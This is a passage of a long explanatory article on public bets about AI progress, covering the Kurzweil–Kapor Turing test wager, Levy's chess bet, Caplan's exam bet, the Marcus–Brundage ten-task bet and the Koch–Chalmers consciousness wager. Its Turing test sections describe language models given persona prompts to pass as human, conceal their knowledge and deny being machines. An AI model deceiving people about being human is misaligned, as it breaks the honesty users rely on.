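| Temtsin and colleagues | University volunteers, no specialists | No limit, 14 minutes on average | GPT-4-Turbo | 3% |
| The bet | Three people the committee picks | 2 hours for each candidate | Not yet chosen | At least two judges of three needed |

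The bet gives a judge two hours with each candidate, sixteen times as long as a judge who splits fifteen minutes equally between two candidates. The judge can return to an earlier answer, ask for the name of a sister mentioned in the first ten minutes, or set a long task and discuss the result. Language models can keep track of far more text than a two-hour conversation produces, so memory alone may not make them fail. Nobody knows whether a persona that works for fifteen minutes would start to irritate the judge after ninety.

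If each of three judges independently had a 73 percent chance of taking the computer for a human, it would convince at least two of them, and so pass the verdict test, roughly 82 percent of the time. With GPT-5's 59 percent, the chance of passing would be 63 percent, and with 36 percent it would be 30 percent. At the rate that Temtsin and colleagues found, about one in 37, it would be only 0.2 percent. Compared with using a single judge, requiring two of three raises a machine's chance of passing if it has a better than 50 percent chance with each judge, and lowers it if its chance is below 50 percent.

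The calculation favors the machine by leaving out the ranking test. It also treats two different questions as the same. Jones and Bergen's judges knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine and had to choose between them, whereas the bet's judges assess each candidate separately. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes an earlier controlled test of the second kind, in which judges accepted real people as human only 67 percent of the time and GPT-4 54 percent.

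The same paper lists the limits of the published tests, which used only text, lasted minutes, relied on judges who did not know the candidates, and did not recruit people to attack the machine. The bet shares two of these limits, because its interviews are also by text and its judges must not know the foils. The ban on acquaintances probably helps the computer a little, if San Diego's students did better because of what they had in common.

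However, knowing the person being imitated may be less of a safeguard against being fooled than it seems. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to imitate one of the paper's authors from ten years of that author's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with the system and another friend who was impersonating the author, and in 7 of 10 rounds they thought the system was the real person. When the author replaced the impersonating friend, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. Both samples are so small that chance could explain the results, and the rules banned questions about shared memories that would have revealed who was real.

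The judges' skill is the biggest unknown. Kapor had in mind a smart judge determined to expose the machine, but most of Jones and Bergen's judges chatted about their day. A judge who had studied the habits of language models might be much better at spotting the machine, and nobody has shown that a machine could fool such a judge for two hours.

### Machines that know too much or refuse to lie

Kapor could win even if machines become far more capable than people. A judge might ask for the product of two eight-digit numbers, a sonnet in Finnish and a summary of Hungarian tax law, all within a minute. An honest, helpful system would supply them and so reveal that it is a machine, because the human foils, who cannot use a computer, would be unable to do the same.

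This problem is fairly easy to fix by telling the machine to hide its knowledge. The persona prompt did this by making the model play someone with ordinary gaps in knowledge. For two hours, the machine must then judge what its character would know on any subject and how long she would take to remember it. That is harder than answering correctly, and it is the reason Kurzweil gave for thinking that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass.

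Training may be a bigger obstacle. AI companies generally train their chatbots not to deny being machines when someone sincerely asks, and a company may not want to be known for winning a prize for deception. Some people who follow the bet expect Kurzweil to lose on a strict reading of the rules because nobody will build a machine to pass convincingly as human.

The experiments suggest that this worry is exaggerated. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models" and said they seem to be really good at it. The machine also doesn't have to come from a reluctant company, because anyone can download LLaMa-3.1-405B and retrain it. Judges picked that model as the human more often than they picked real people. Still, a team with enough money and skill has to want to do the work, and a $20,000 prize that goes to charity is a small incentive.

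If the computer loses in 2029 because it displays too much knowledge or will not lie, the Foundation should pay Kapor's charity. But such a loss would not support his essay's prediction that machines would lack something people have.

### What the committee can decide

The rules leave so much to the committee that its choices could decide the bet. The committee appoints the judges and foils "using its best judgment" and writes the instructions for all participants. Judges don't have to know anything about AI. The rules would allow a panel of three researchers who test language models or a panel of three retired teachers, and the two panels might easily reach different verdicts on the same computer.

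The choice of foils matters nearly as much, because the computer needs to match only two of them in the ranking, and dull or evasive foils are easier to match. A foil who understands how language models write could make this harder, for example by being rude or telling a story that digresses and then returns to its point.

Kurzweil and Kapor can also change the rules by agreement, as can the committee if either of them is unavailable, but only if the rules turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or at odds with Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence. Turing's intent is the ground most open to interpretation. Kurzweil's side might argue that identifying a machine because it is too good at arithmetic defeats the purpose of the test, while Kapor's side might argue the same about a machine that passes by using slang and making typing errors.

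Both complaints have some merit, so the best time to deal with them is before anyone knows which computer will compete. The committee could tell judges not to count unusual knowledge as evidence of a machine, and choose judges who have practised against language models. The committee has one member from each side, so the third member would probably cast the deciding vote on such proposals.

### Where the bet stands

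The bet appears to be still open. No official session seems to have taken place by October 2026, and neither man seems to have conceded or claimed the money in response to the recent experiments. Kurzweil still predicts a pass by 2029, and in La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* (2026) he allows that the date may be conservative. Since he still puts the pass in the future, he probably does not think GPT-4.5 has won him the bet.

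Kurzweil's date of 2029 used to seem much bolder. Turing said in 1952 that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed the test. Kurzweil told RIA Novosti that after he first named 2029, about a thousand people met at Stanford University to discuss the forecast, and that they also thought it would take a century.

Forecasters lean toward Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, whether a computer would pass under the bet's terms. The 525 people who had answered by 30 October 2025 gave it an 85 percent chance. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a market that pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, stood at 60 percent on 13 July 2025. Both forecasts are about a year old and predate the fifteen-minute results and the latest version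 of the Canterbury study.

Metaculus had a related question about when an AI would first pass a long Turing test with informed judges who try to expose it as a machine. In the same October 2025 reading, the median forecast was May 2029, with a quarter of the probability after October 2033. That implies a somewhat better than even chance by the end of 2029, well below the 85 percent for the bet. The gap may exist because the two questions attracted different forecasters, or because forecasters expect Kurzweil and Kapor's committee to choose judges who are easier to fool.

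## Wagers on lists of tasks: Levy, Caplan, Marcus and Brundage

Kapor and Kurzweil's bet depends on whether a few judges mistake a machine for a human in conversation. Other bettors have replaced "human-level intelligence" with tasks named in advance, such as winning a chess match or passing an exam. It is much easier to tell whether a machine has done one of these, but the machine might be able to do that task and nothing else. More recent bets therefore use lists of tasks.

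### Levy's chess bet

In August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh, the Scottish chess champion David Levy won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher. McCarthy said that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, each took half of the bet. Levy was earning £895 a year at the time. Other researchers joined in later, and accounts of the final total differ. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives £1,000, while others give £1,250.

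In August 1978 Levy played CHESS 4.7, the strongest program of the day, in Toronto and won the match 3.5–1.5. The program won one game and drew another, so Levy would have lost a bet about a single game. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* describes the wager as a claim that no computer would "beat him", which could mean in a game or in a match. The Chesspedia specifies a match.

Levy said afterwards that he had been right in 1968, but that his opponent was much stronger than he had thought possible. In 1973 he had correctly predicted that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He first lost a match to a computer in December 1989, about eleven years later than McCarthy had forecast, when the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0. By then, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, he had not competed seriously for more than ten years.

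Levy's longer forecast was less successful. In 1973 he also doubted that any program would earn the title of International Master, one rank below grandmaster, before the end of the century, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess, so even its win was weak evidence that machines were approaching general intelligence.

### Caplan's exam bet

An economics exam tests a wider range of reasoning than chess does. ChatGPT got a D on the autumn 2022 labour economics midterm set by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and he thought the enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, bet against him in January 2023, each staking $500.

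By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI system that Barnett chooses. The system gets one attempt at each, and Barnett wins if it earns an A on at least five. Because Caplan grades the exams himself, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam and substitute an earlier one.

Caplan changed his mind within three months. A reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, and Caplan scored it 73 out of 100 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. An A required 60, and only three of his students had done better. The model's worst answer, which earned 3 out of 10, missed that licensing car mechanics raises their wages if the quality of their work stays the same. Caplan, who had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even chance of an A by 2029, wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me".

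Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his own blog post. He then gave it an exam he had only just written, and it got an A, which makes that explanation unlikely (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

Caplan did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. That fits a model that gets an A about nine times in ten, which would earn at least five As in six exams 89 percent of the time. If it got an A eight times in ten, the figure would be 66 percent. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure GPT-4 could win him the bet. Caplan seems not to have paid by October 2026, but models have improved so much since GPT-4 that he will almost certainly lose.

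A reader of Caplan's original post had already pointed out the flaw in his reasoning, which is that someone who predicts that every new technology will disappoint may be right 95 percent of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of deep learning, offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defines AGI as a flexible, general intelligence that is about as resourceful and reliable as a person's, or more so. To make this testable, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis chose five tasks:

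- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

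Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these in 2029. Marcus argued that doing only one or two would not show that a machine had general intelligence.

Marcus's main reason for doubt was that learning systems have little data on unusual situations. They have plenty of examples of ordinary ones, so they handle those well and look nearly finished. He pointed out that a Tesla had recently driven itself into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Musk had also been promising since 2015 that self-driving cars were about two years away.

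Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's $100,000 within hours, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, who formulated the Maes–Garreau law, offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, called on Musk to accept the bet or admit that his forecast was a hunch. Musk did neither, but people turn down bets for many reasons, so his silence is weak evidence about what he believed.

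In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus quotes a bolder guess that Musk made in April 2024, that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million that it would not, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not reply, and his staff did not answer when The Wall Street Journal asked about it. A prediction market set up by one of Marcus's readers put the chance that Musk would decline at 93 percent.

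Musk would have been unwise to accept because, as Marcus explained, the sceptics needed to find only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not. This would have been easy at the end of 2025, since METR found that Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, failed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

Musk's dates have moved in both directions:

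| Date of forecast | What Musk predicted | When |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AGI | By 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 |
| Late 2025 | AGI at his own company, xAI | Perhaps 2026, or within a couple of years |

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reports the last two dates and suggests that he was promoting his companies. The earlier change has a more innocent explanation, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between 2022 and 2024 and many people moved their forecasts earlier. Putting AGI off by another year just as the deadline was about to pass is harder to defend. Musk's original date may still prove the most accurate of the four, and Hassabis now gives much the same one.

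### The terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus eventually found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 and expected rapid progress. On 30 December 2024 they agreed, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, that Brundage would win if AI systems could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The right-hand column is a judgement based on the evidence available in October 2026.

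| | Task | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | Contested |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text | Contested |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of The New York Times's obituaries, without obvious inventions | Contested |
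| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Contested |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Contested |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description or by working with a non-expert | Contested |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Unmet |
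| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement | Unmet |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Contested |
| 10 | Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Apparently met |

Marcus and Brundage expected ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks, human experts the next two, and only the most proficient people the last four. A system that did the first six would still have to do two of the last four.

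The loser gives to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses. Brundage therefore breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. If he were 80 percent sure of winning, he would expect to lose $2,400 (0.2 × 20,000 − 0.8 × 2,000). In January 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance of winning.

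The odds show little about Marcus's view. He comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is more than about 9 percent, so he could sensibly take the bet whether he was certain to win or expected to lose. According to a note in the terms, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, not any lack of confidence on Marcus's part.

Both men also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result determines only who chooses the charity for the loser's money. This reduces each man's possible gain and loss in the same proportion, so the break-even probabilities are unchanged.

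A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet, and can take months to do so. The judges must decide whether each task is *feasible* at a modest cost, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide. The task doesn't need to have been done already, which helps Brundage, because companies have little reason to build an obituary writer for a bet. Engineers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

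### The ten tasks in late 2026

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia chips, and Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, as Fortune (2026) reported. Marcus also estimated that Astra might do one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

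That estimate looks severe, but there is little evidence for most of the tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus mainly asks how robust the model's new abilities are. He expects it to do best where a computer can verify the answer. This distinction is useful for sorting the tasks, because a system that can check its own work can keep trying until it succeeds.

Task 10 fits that description best. A proof checker is software that confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that an unreleased model produced the proof and that OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Formalising a proof that difficult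 is probably harder than most of what the bet requires.

It is still only one proof. Marcus and Brundage later made the task easier by limiting it to proofs that rely on results already in the libraries of formal mathematics, but they proposed a test on 20 papers from different areas, with no failures allowed. A system that succeeded with 95 percent of papers would pass this test only 36 percent of the time. Repeated attempts should help, though a proof checker cannot verify that the formal theorem matches the intended meaning of the original paper. "Apparently met" seems fair for task 10, but nobody has published the 20-paper test.

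The Navier–Stokes announcement also makes task 9 contested. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the problem is so famous and has been open for so long that a correct solution would surely be of that calibre. It is less clear that it would be "paradigm-shifting", since mathematicians can settle a question without changing how they think about the subject. Independent mathematicians still have to examine the result. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with a discovery that another model made. The warning matters more for Huang's claim than for the bet, which allows more than one system.

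Progress on video games has been extremely fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When it came out in spring 2026, the best models scored below 1 percent, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score seems more relevant to task 4 because the bet allows engineers to adapt a system to the task.

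Diario TI points out that these puzzles are self-contained and have no element of chance. Many commercial games require quick reactions or involve other players. Astra has come close to the second half of the task, which is to solve original puzzles, but the puzzles do not show that it could learn "almost any" new game.

Task 6 depends on how literally the judges read "bug-free". Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but expert programmers direct and review the work. AGI Society lists a score of 57.9 percent for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, so Astra's performance there is far from reliable. Human programmers would also fail the task if "bug-free" were read literally. Steve McConnell's textbook *Code Complete* reports about one defect per 2,000 lines in Microsoft's released software, or about five in a 10,000-line program. If the judges accept code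 with as few bugs as a good company's, the task may already be feasible.

Nobody seems to have tested a 2026 model on films or novels in the way the first two tasks require. In 2024 Google showed its Gemini model answering questions about a 44-minute Buster Keaton comedy, but critics have been writing about that film for a century, so the model could have learned the plot from text. Marzena Karpinska and colleagues ran a better test for novels in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024). Readers of recently published books wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. The best model judged both claims correctly in 56 percent of the pairs, compared with 97 percent for people and 25 percent for guessing. Models have become much better at long texts since then, and a repeat could well move task 2 into the "apparently met" column.

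Biographies and legal briefs require many facts to be correct. If an obituary contains 50 facts and the system gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it will produce an obituary free of errors only 61 percent of the time, although most readers would trust any single sentence. The wording is slightly less strict for obituaries, where only "obvious" inventions count, than for briefs, where one invented case is a failure.

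Lawyers have filed briefs citing cases invented by AI. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI, which had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. These entries come from careless use of ordinary chatbots, whereas the bet concerns what a team could build with about ten person-weeks of work. Such a team could make the system look up every case it cites. The remaining dispute would be whether its arguments were cogent and persuasive, which only lawyers and judges can assess.

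The book and screenplay tasks are furthest from completion. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues found in 2025 that people with advanced training in writing could prefer AI passages to human ones once the researchers had trained a model on the complete works of the author it imitated. But the passages were at most about 450 words long, and a 90,000-word book is 200 times that length. No machine seems to have written a whole book or screenplay that serious critics rank with the prizewinners.

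If the judges ruled on AI as it stood in October 2026 and gave Brundage every contested task, he would have exactly eight. AI has until the end of 2027 to improve, but if it still cannot do the book and screenplay tasks by then, he needs all the others to win.

### Did Marcus move the goalposts?

Marcus's critics accuse him of making the test harder as machines improve. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* notes that Marcus helped develop a published definition of AGI, which compares a machine with a well-educated adult, but answered Huang with the ten tasks instead. Forrester argues that several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

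The 2022 and 2024 lists support part of this charge. The bet with Brundage keeps four of the original five tasks and omits cooking, because the two men did not want the result to depend on robotics. The six additions include the prizewinning books, screenplays and discoveries, and the pass mark rose from three out of five to eight out of ten. A system could have passed in 2022 by understanding films and novels and converting proofs, but under the 2024 bet it must also do at least one thing that would make a person famous.

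Marcus first included the masterpieces in April 2024, in his answer to Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human. They suited that forecast, because a machine smarter than every human should be able to match the best novelists. They fit less well in a bet about AGI, since hardly anyone with general intelligence could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. But Brundage agreed to the list and gave long odds on it. He and Marcus also claimed only that eight successes would be strong evidence *for* AGI, which does not imply that a system with seven lacks it.

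So the ten tasks are a poor way to show that AGI has not arrived, and Forrester is right to object to using them against Huang. But Marcus's conclusion does not depend on the hardest tasks. If Astra can do at most two of the ten, it fails at least two of the four that he and Brundage expected ordinary adults to be able to do. A stronger criticism would challenge his scoring of those four.

Marcus also argues that other people have changed the definition of AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They say some people have since redefined it as high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work, often when they had a commercial interest in declaring success. This is a fair criticism of Huang,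 who gave no definition. But Marcus may have done the same, since the criticism does not explain why his own pass mark rose.

Some of his smaller changes made the tests harder and others made them easier. In June 2024 he added a requirement to the 2022 offer that a single system do all three tasks, which the word "general" already seems to imply. In the bet with Brundage, the amendment about obituaries made the task harder, while the one about proofs made it easier.

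The 2022 list is better for holding Marcus to his predictions. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that AI would do more than two of its five tasks before 2030, but they also heavily favoured Marcus to win his bet against Brundage. If both forecasts are right, Marcus will beat Brundage but would have lost the bet he offered Musk, who ignored it.

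## The Koch–Chalmers wager and bets on machine consciousness

A machine could do all ten of Marcus and Brundage's tasks and still feel nothing. The best-known bet about consciousness concerns human brains, so it would not settle whether a machine feels anything either. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet David Chalmers, who later rebuilt Good's argument, that scientists would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch lost in 2023 and made a new bet for 2048.

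Nobody seems to have made a public bet that pays out directly on whether a machine is conscious. People who want to bet on the subject have had to bet on proxies, mostly other people's opinions.

### The bet in Bremen

In the mid-1980s Koch began working with Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Crick had helped to reduce heredity to a few properties of a small set of molecules, and the two hoped to do something similar for consciousness. They looked for its neural correlates, the minimal brain activity sufficient for a particular experience, and set aside the question of what causes consciousness.

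One way to look for the neural correlates of consciousness uses binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different picture, the viewer is aware of one picture, then the other. The pictures stay the same, so any brain activity that changes with the viewer's experience is a candidate. According to *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (Quanta Magazine, 2023), a 1996 description of the effect excited Crick so much that he expected scientists to find the correlates by the end of the century.

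Chalmers was known for distinguishing the "hard problem" of why any physical process comes with experience at all from easier questions about how the mind works. He and Koch made their bet, for a case of wine, in a bar in Bremen, Germany, after a day of conference lectures. By 2017 neither could remember the exact terms.

Per Snaprud, a Swedish journalist, interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet and kept the cassette. Snaprud reports in New Scientist (2018) that Chalmers says on the tape that the signature had to be "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties". Chalmers thought they had said fewer than ten, and added that "it will be clear in 25 years". An intrinsic property belongs to the neuron itself, such as its pattern of electrical firing or the genes that control which chemicals it makes.

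These terms are stricter than in most retellings, since Koch could win only if special cells were found, not just some pattern of brain activity. But the terms did not specify how many neurons make a small set, or who would decide whether the matter was clear.

### Koch changes his mind about neurons

Early candidates for the neural basis of consciousness did badly. In 1998 Koch favoured neurons firing together about 40 times a second. He and Crick later favoured the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In a case published in 2014, electrically stimulating this area made a woman stare blankly until the stimulation stopped. But another patient stayed fully conscious after encephalitis destroyed his claustrum.

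Researchers increasingly turned from looking for special cells to studying networks. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many specialised processes can use it. In Stanislas Dehaene's version, the front of the cortex is central to this broadcast. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi devised and Koch adopted, identifies consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another as a single whole. Tononi calls this measure phi and expects it to be highest in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex.

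Koch's new theory made his bet harder to win. When Snaprud sent Koch and Chalmers the recording, Koch proposed the connections between neurons in the hot zone as the intrinsic properties. Chalmers replied that phi is a property of a network, not of particular neurons. He also doubted that the hot zone was a small set. Of the brain's 86 billion neurons, 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which people can lose without losing consciousness. That leaves 17 billion, and a zone covering much of the back of the cortex probably contains billions of them.

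Chalmers made the stronger case in this exchange. Koch agreed that particular neurons were unlikely to have a "magical" property, and in 2018 he conceded that a discovery by the deadline was also unlikely.

### The experiment that tested two theories

Both men took part in a large experiment that tested the two theories against each other. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published it in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Dehaene, Tononi and Koch helped decide in advance what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

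The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter shapes, each for half a second, one second or a second and a half. They had to spot particular targets, such as one face and one object. In each block of trials, half the pictures had nothing to do with the task, which helped the researchers separate brain activity that goes with seeing from activity that goes with doing the task. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102 others. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

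| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Predicted mainly at the back of the cortex, and found there | Predicted at the front too; found for the type of picture, but not for its identity and hardly for its orientation |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Predicted steady activity at the back; found for the type of picture but not for its orientation | Predicted a burst at the front when it appears and another when it vanishes; found only the first |
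| Which areas act together? | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back; found only brief synchrony | Predicted brief synchrony between front and back; not found with the planned measure, found with an additional one |

The missing second burst is the strongest evidence against Dehaene's version of the workspace theory. When a picture of a face gives way to a blank screen, the viewer's experience changes, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pair of bursts. Poor equipment probably doesn't explain this, because many of those electrodes responded when the picture appeared, and electrodes in visual areas detected its disappearance.

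The missing synchrony is an equally central failure for integrated information theory, but the evidence for it is weaker because the researchers had only 12 electrodes in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain.

The results did not force either side to abandon its theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where the theorists think consciousness arises in the brain, not the mathematical or computational ideas at the centre of the theories. Dehaene could move the workspace to another part of the brain and keep the idea of broadcasting. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on measuring consciousness, workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the results.

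### The concession and the new bet

Koch conceded on 23 June 2023 at a conference at New York University, the same evening researchers presented the first results of this experiment. John Horgan, the journalist who had called the singularity movement a cult, attended and writes in Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* that Koch lost because of the word "clear". "It's clear that things are not clear," Chalmers said. Koch agreed, left the stage and came back with the wine.

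The results did not decide the bet, though they made it easier for Koch to concede, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* describes them as backing up the concession. The researchers were trying to refute two theories, not to discover the correlates of consciousness, and none of their methods recorded single neurons. Even if integrated information theory had passed every test, Koch would have had good evidence for a network in the back of the cortex, which Chalmers had already said would not count.

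Koch then bet that researchers would achieve the missing clarity within another 25 years, by 2048, when he will be 91 and Chalmers 82. Chalmers accepted with a handshake and said, "I hope I lose, but I suspect I'll win." Horgan also expects Chalmers to win.

Neither man seems to have published written terms. Koch's chances are much better if any well-established pattern of brain activity counts than if he again needs a small set of special neurons, which he now doubts exists. Work on the two theories continues. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), who include Koch and Tononi, have published a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons much more freely than in humans.

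### Why a win for Koch would leave machines undecided

Suppose that in 2048 everyone agrees that a person sees red exactly when certain cells fire in a certain rhythm. An AI system has no such cells, but it might have something that does the same job. We would still not know whether seeing red depends on the job the cells do, their rhythm or their chemistry. Studying more people would not settle this, because all three always occur together in people.

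Someone who had seen only pendulum clocks might discover that they keep time when, and only when, a weight swings freely. This would be true of every clock he had examined, but he could not infer from it that a quartz watch does not keep time. He could settle the question by comparing the watch with the sun, but nobody has a comparable independent check for consciousness.

Chalmers told Snaprud that finding a correlate is different from finding an explanation, and he expects a full theory to take 100 or 200 years. Koch said that correlates would also help with practical problems, such as telling whether a brain-damaged patient who cannot communicate is conscious. His planned "consciousness-o-meter" would test for this by sending magnetic pulses into the brain. The device could be extremely useful in hospitals without helping to determine whether a computer is conscious.

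A win for Chalmers would not be evidence against machine consciousness either. He doubts that neuroscientists will find the signature by 2048, but he takes the possibility of conscious AI seriously.

### Hanson's offer to Caplan

The economist Robin Hanson has written at length about brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer simulations of particular human brains. In July 2017 he argued that people would come to see ems as having feelings. His colleague Bryan Caplan had criticised his work on the subject.

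Hanson based his argument on a ten-year-old survey in which people had rated a robot low on capacities such as pain, pleasure and desire. He thought the robot scored low because it did not act as if it had them. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on an extended survey that would include fictional robots from series such as *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*. Hanson would win if people thought we should avoid hurting the characters that act as if they have feelings.

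This bet would have been quick and cheap to settle, but it measures how people respond to fiction. The answer could easily be "yes" without any machine being conscious, since human actors play the robots in *Westworld*. It could also be "no" for a conscious machine. An em that checked invoices all day and had no face or voice might get the same low ratings as the robot in the original survey.

Caplan declined on his blog at Econlib. He gave little weight to a single academic paper on such a strange topic, and did not think the bet had much to do with how people would treat ems. He added that many people endorse vegetarianism but still eat meat, so what people say about ems in a survey would not predict how they treat ems. His last reason is the best one. The first is weaker because, as one reader pointed out, someone who distrusts a survey should be glad to bet on a larger and more careful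 one. Another reader expected the reverse of Caplan's last point, that people would insist ems are just programs but treat them like humans after talking to them.

Caplan instead proposed to bet that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay Caplan up front, and Caplan would pay him back with winnings if either event happened while both were alive.

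Legal rights are easier to verify than feelings, but they are poor evidence of feelings. Companies can own property and sue without feeling anything, and a legislature might give AI systems some rights for similar practical reasons. Horses almost certainly feel pain, but they have no legal right to stop working.

In the comments, Joshua Fox wrote that he and Hanson had made a related bet, without describing its terms there.

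### Kurzweil's prediction that people will accept conscious machines

Kurzweil's forecasts about consciousness are also about what people will believe. In a 2007 interview quoted by Closer to Truth, he predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and argue about it as people do. He did not think science could settle whether they were right, because each of us experiences only our own consciousness.

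In the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil said he would believe that a machine was conscious if it validly passed the Turing test, though he acknowledged that not everyone would agree. If he won his bet with Kapor, he would therefore conclude that the machine was conscious, even though the rules of the bet do not support that conclusion.

In April 2026 the news site gentic.news published *Ray Kurzweil Predicts AI Consciousness Acceptance by 2026* (2026), but the article, which the site labels as AI-generated, says only that 2026 would bring a revival of the philosophical debate. Its quotation from Kurzweil, "The delay won't be long", gives no year.

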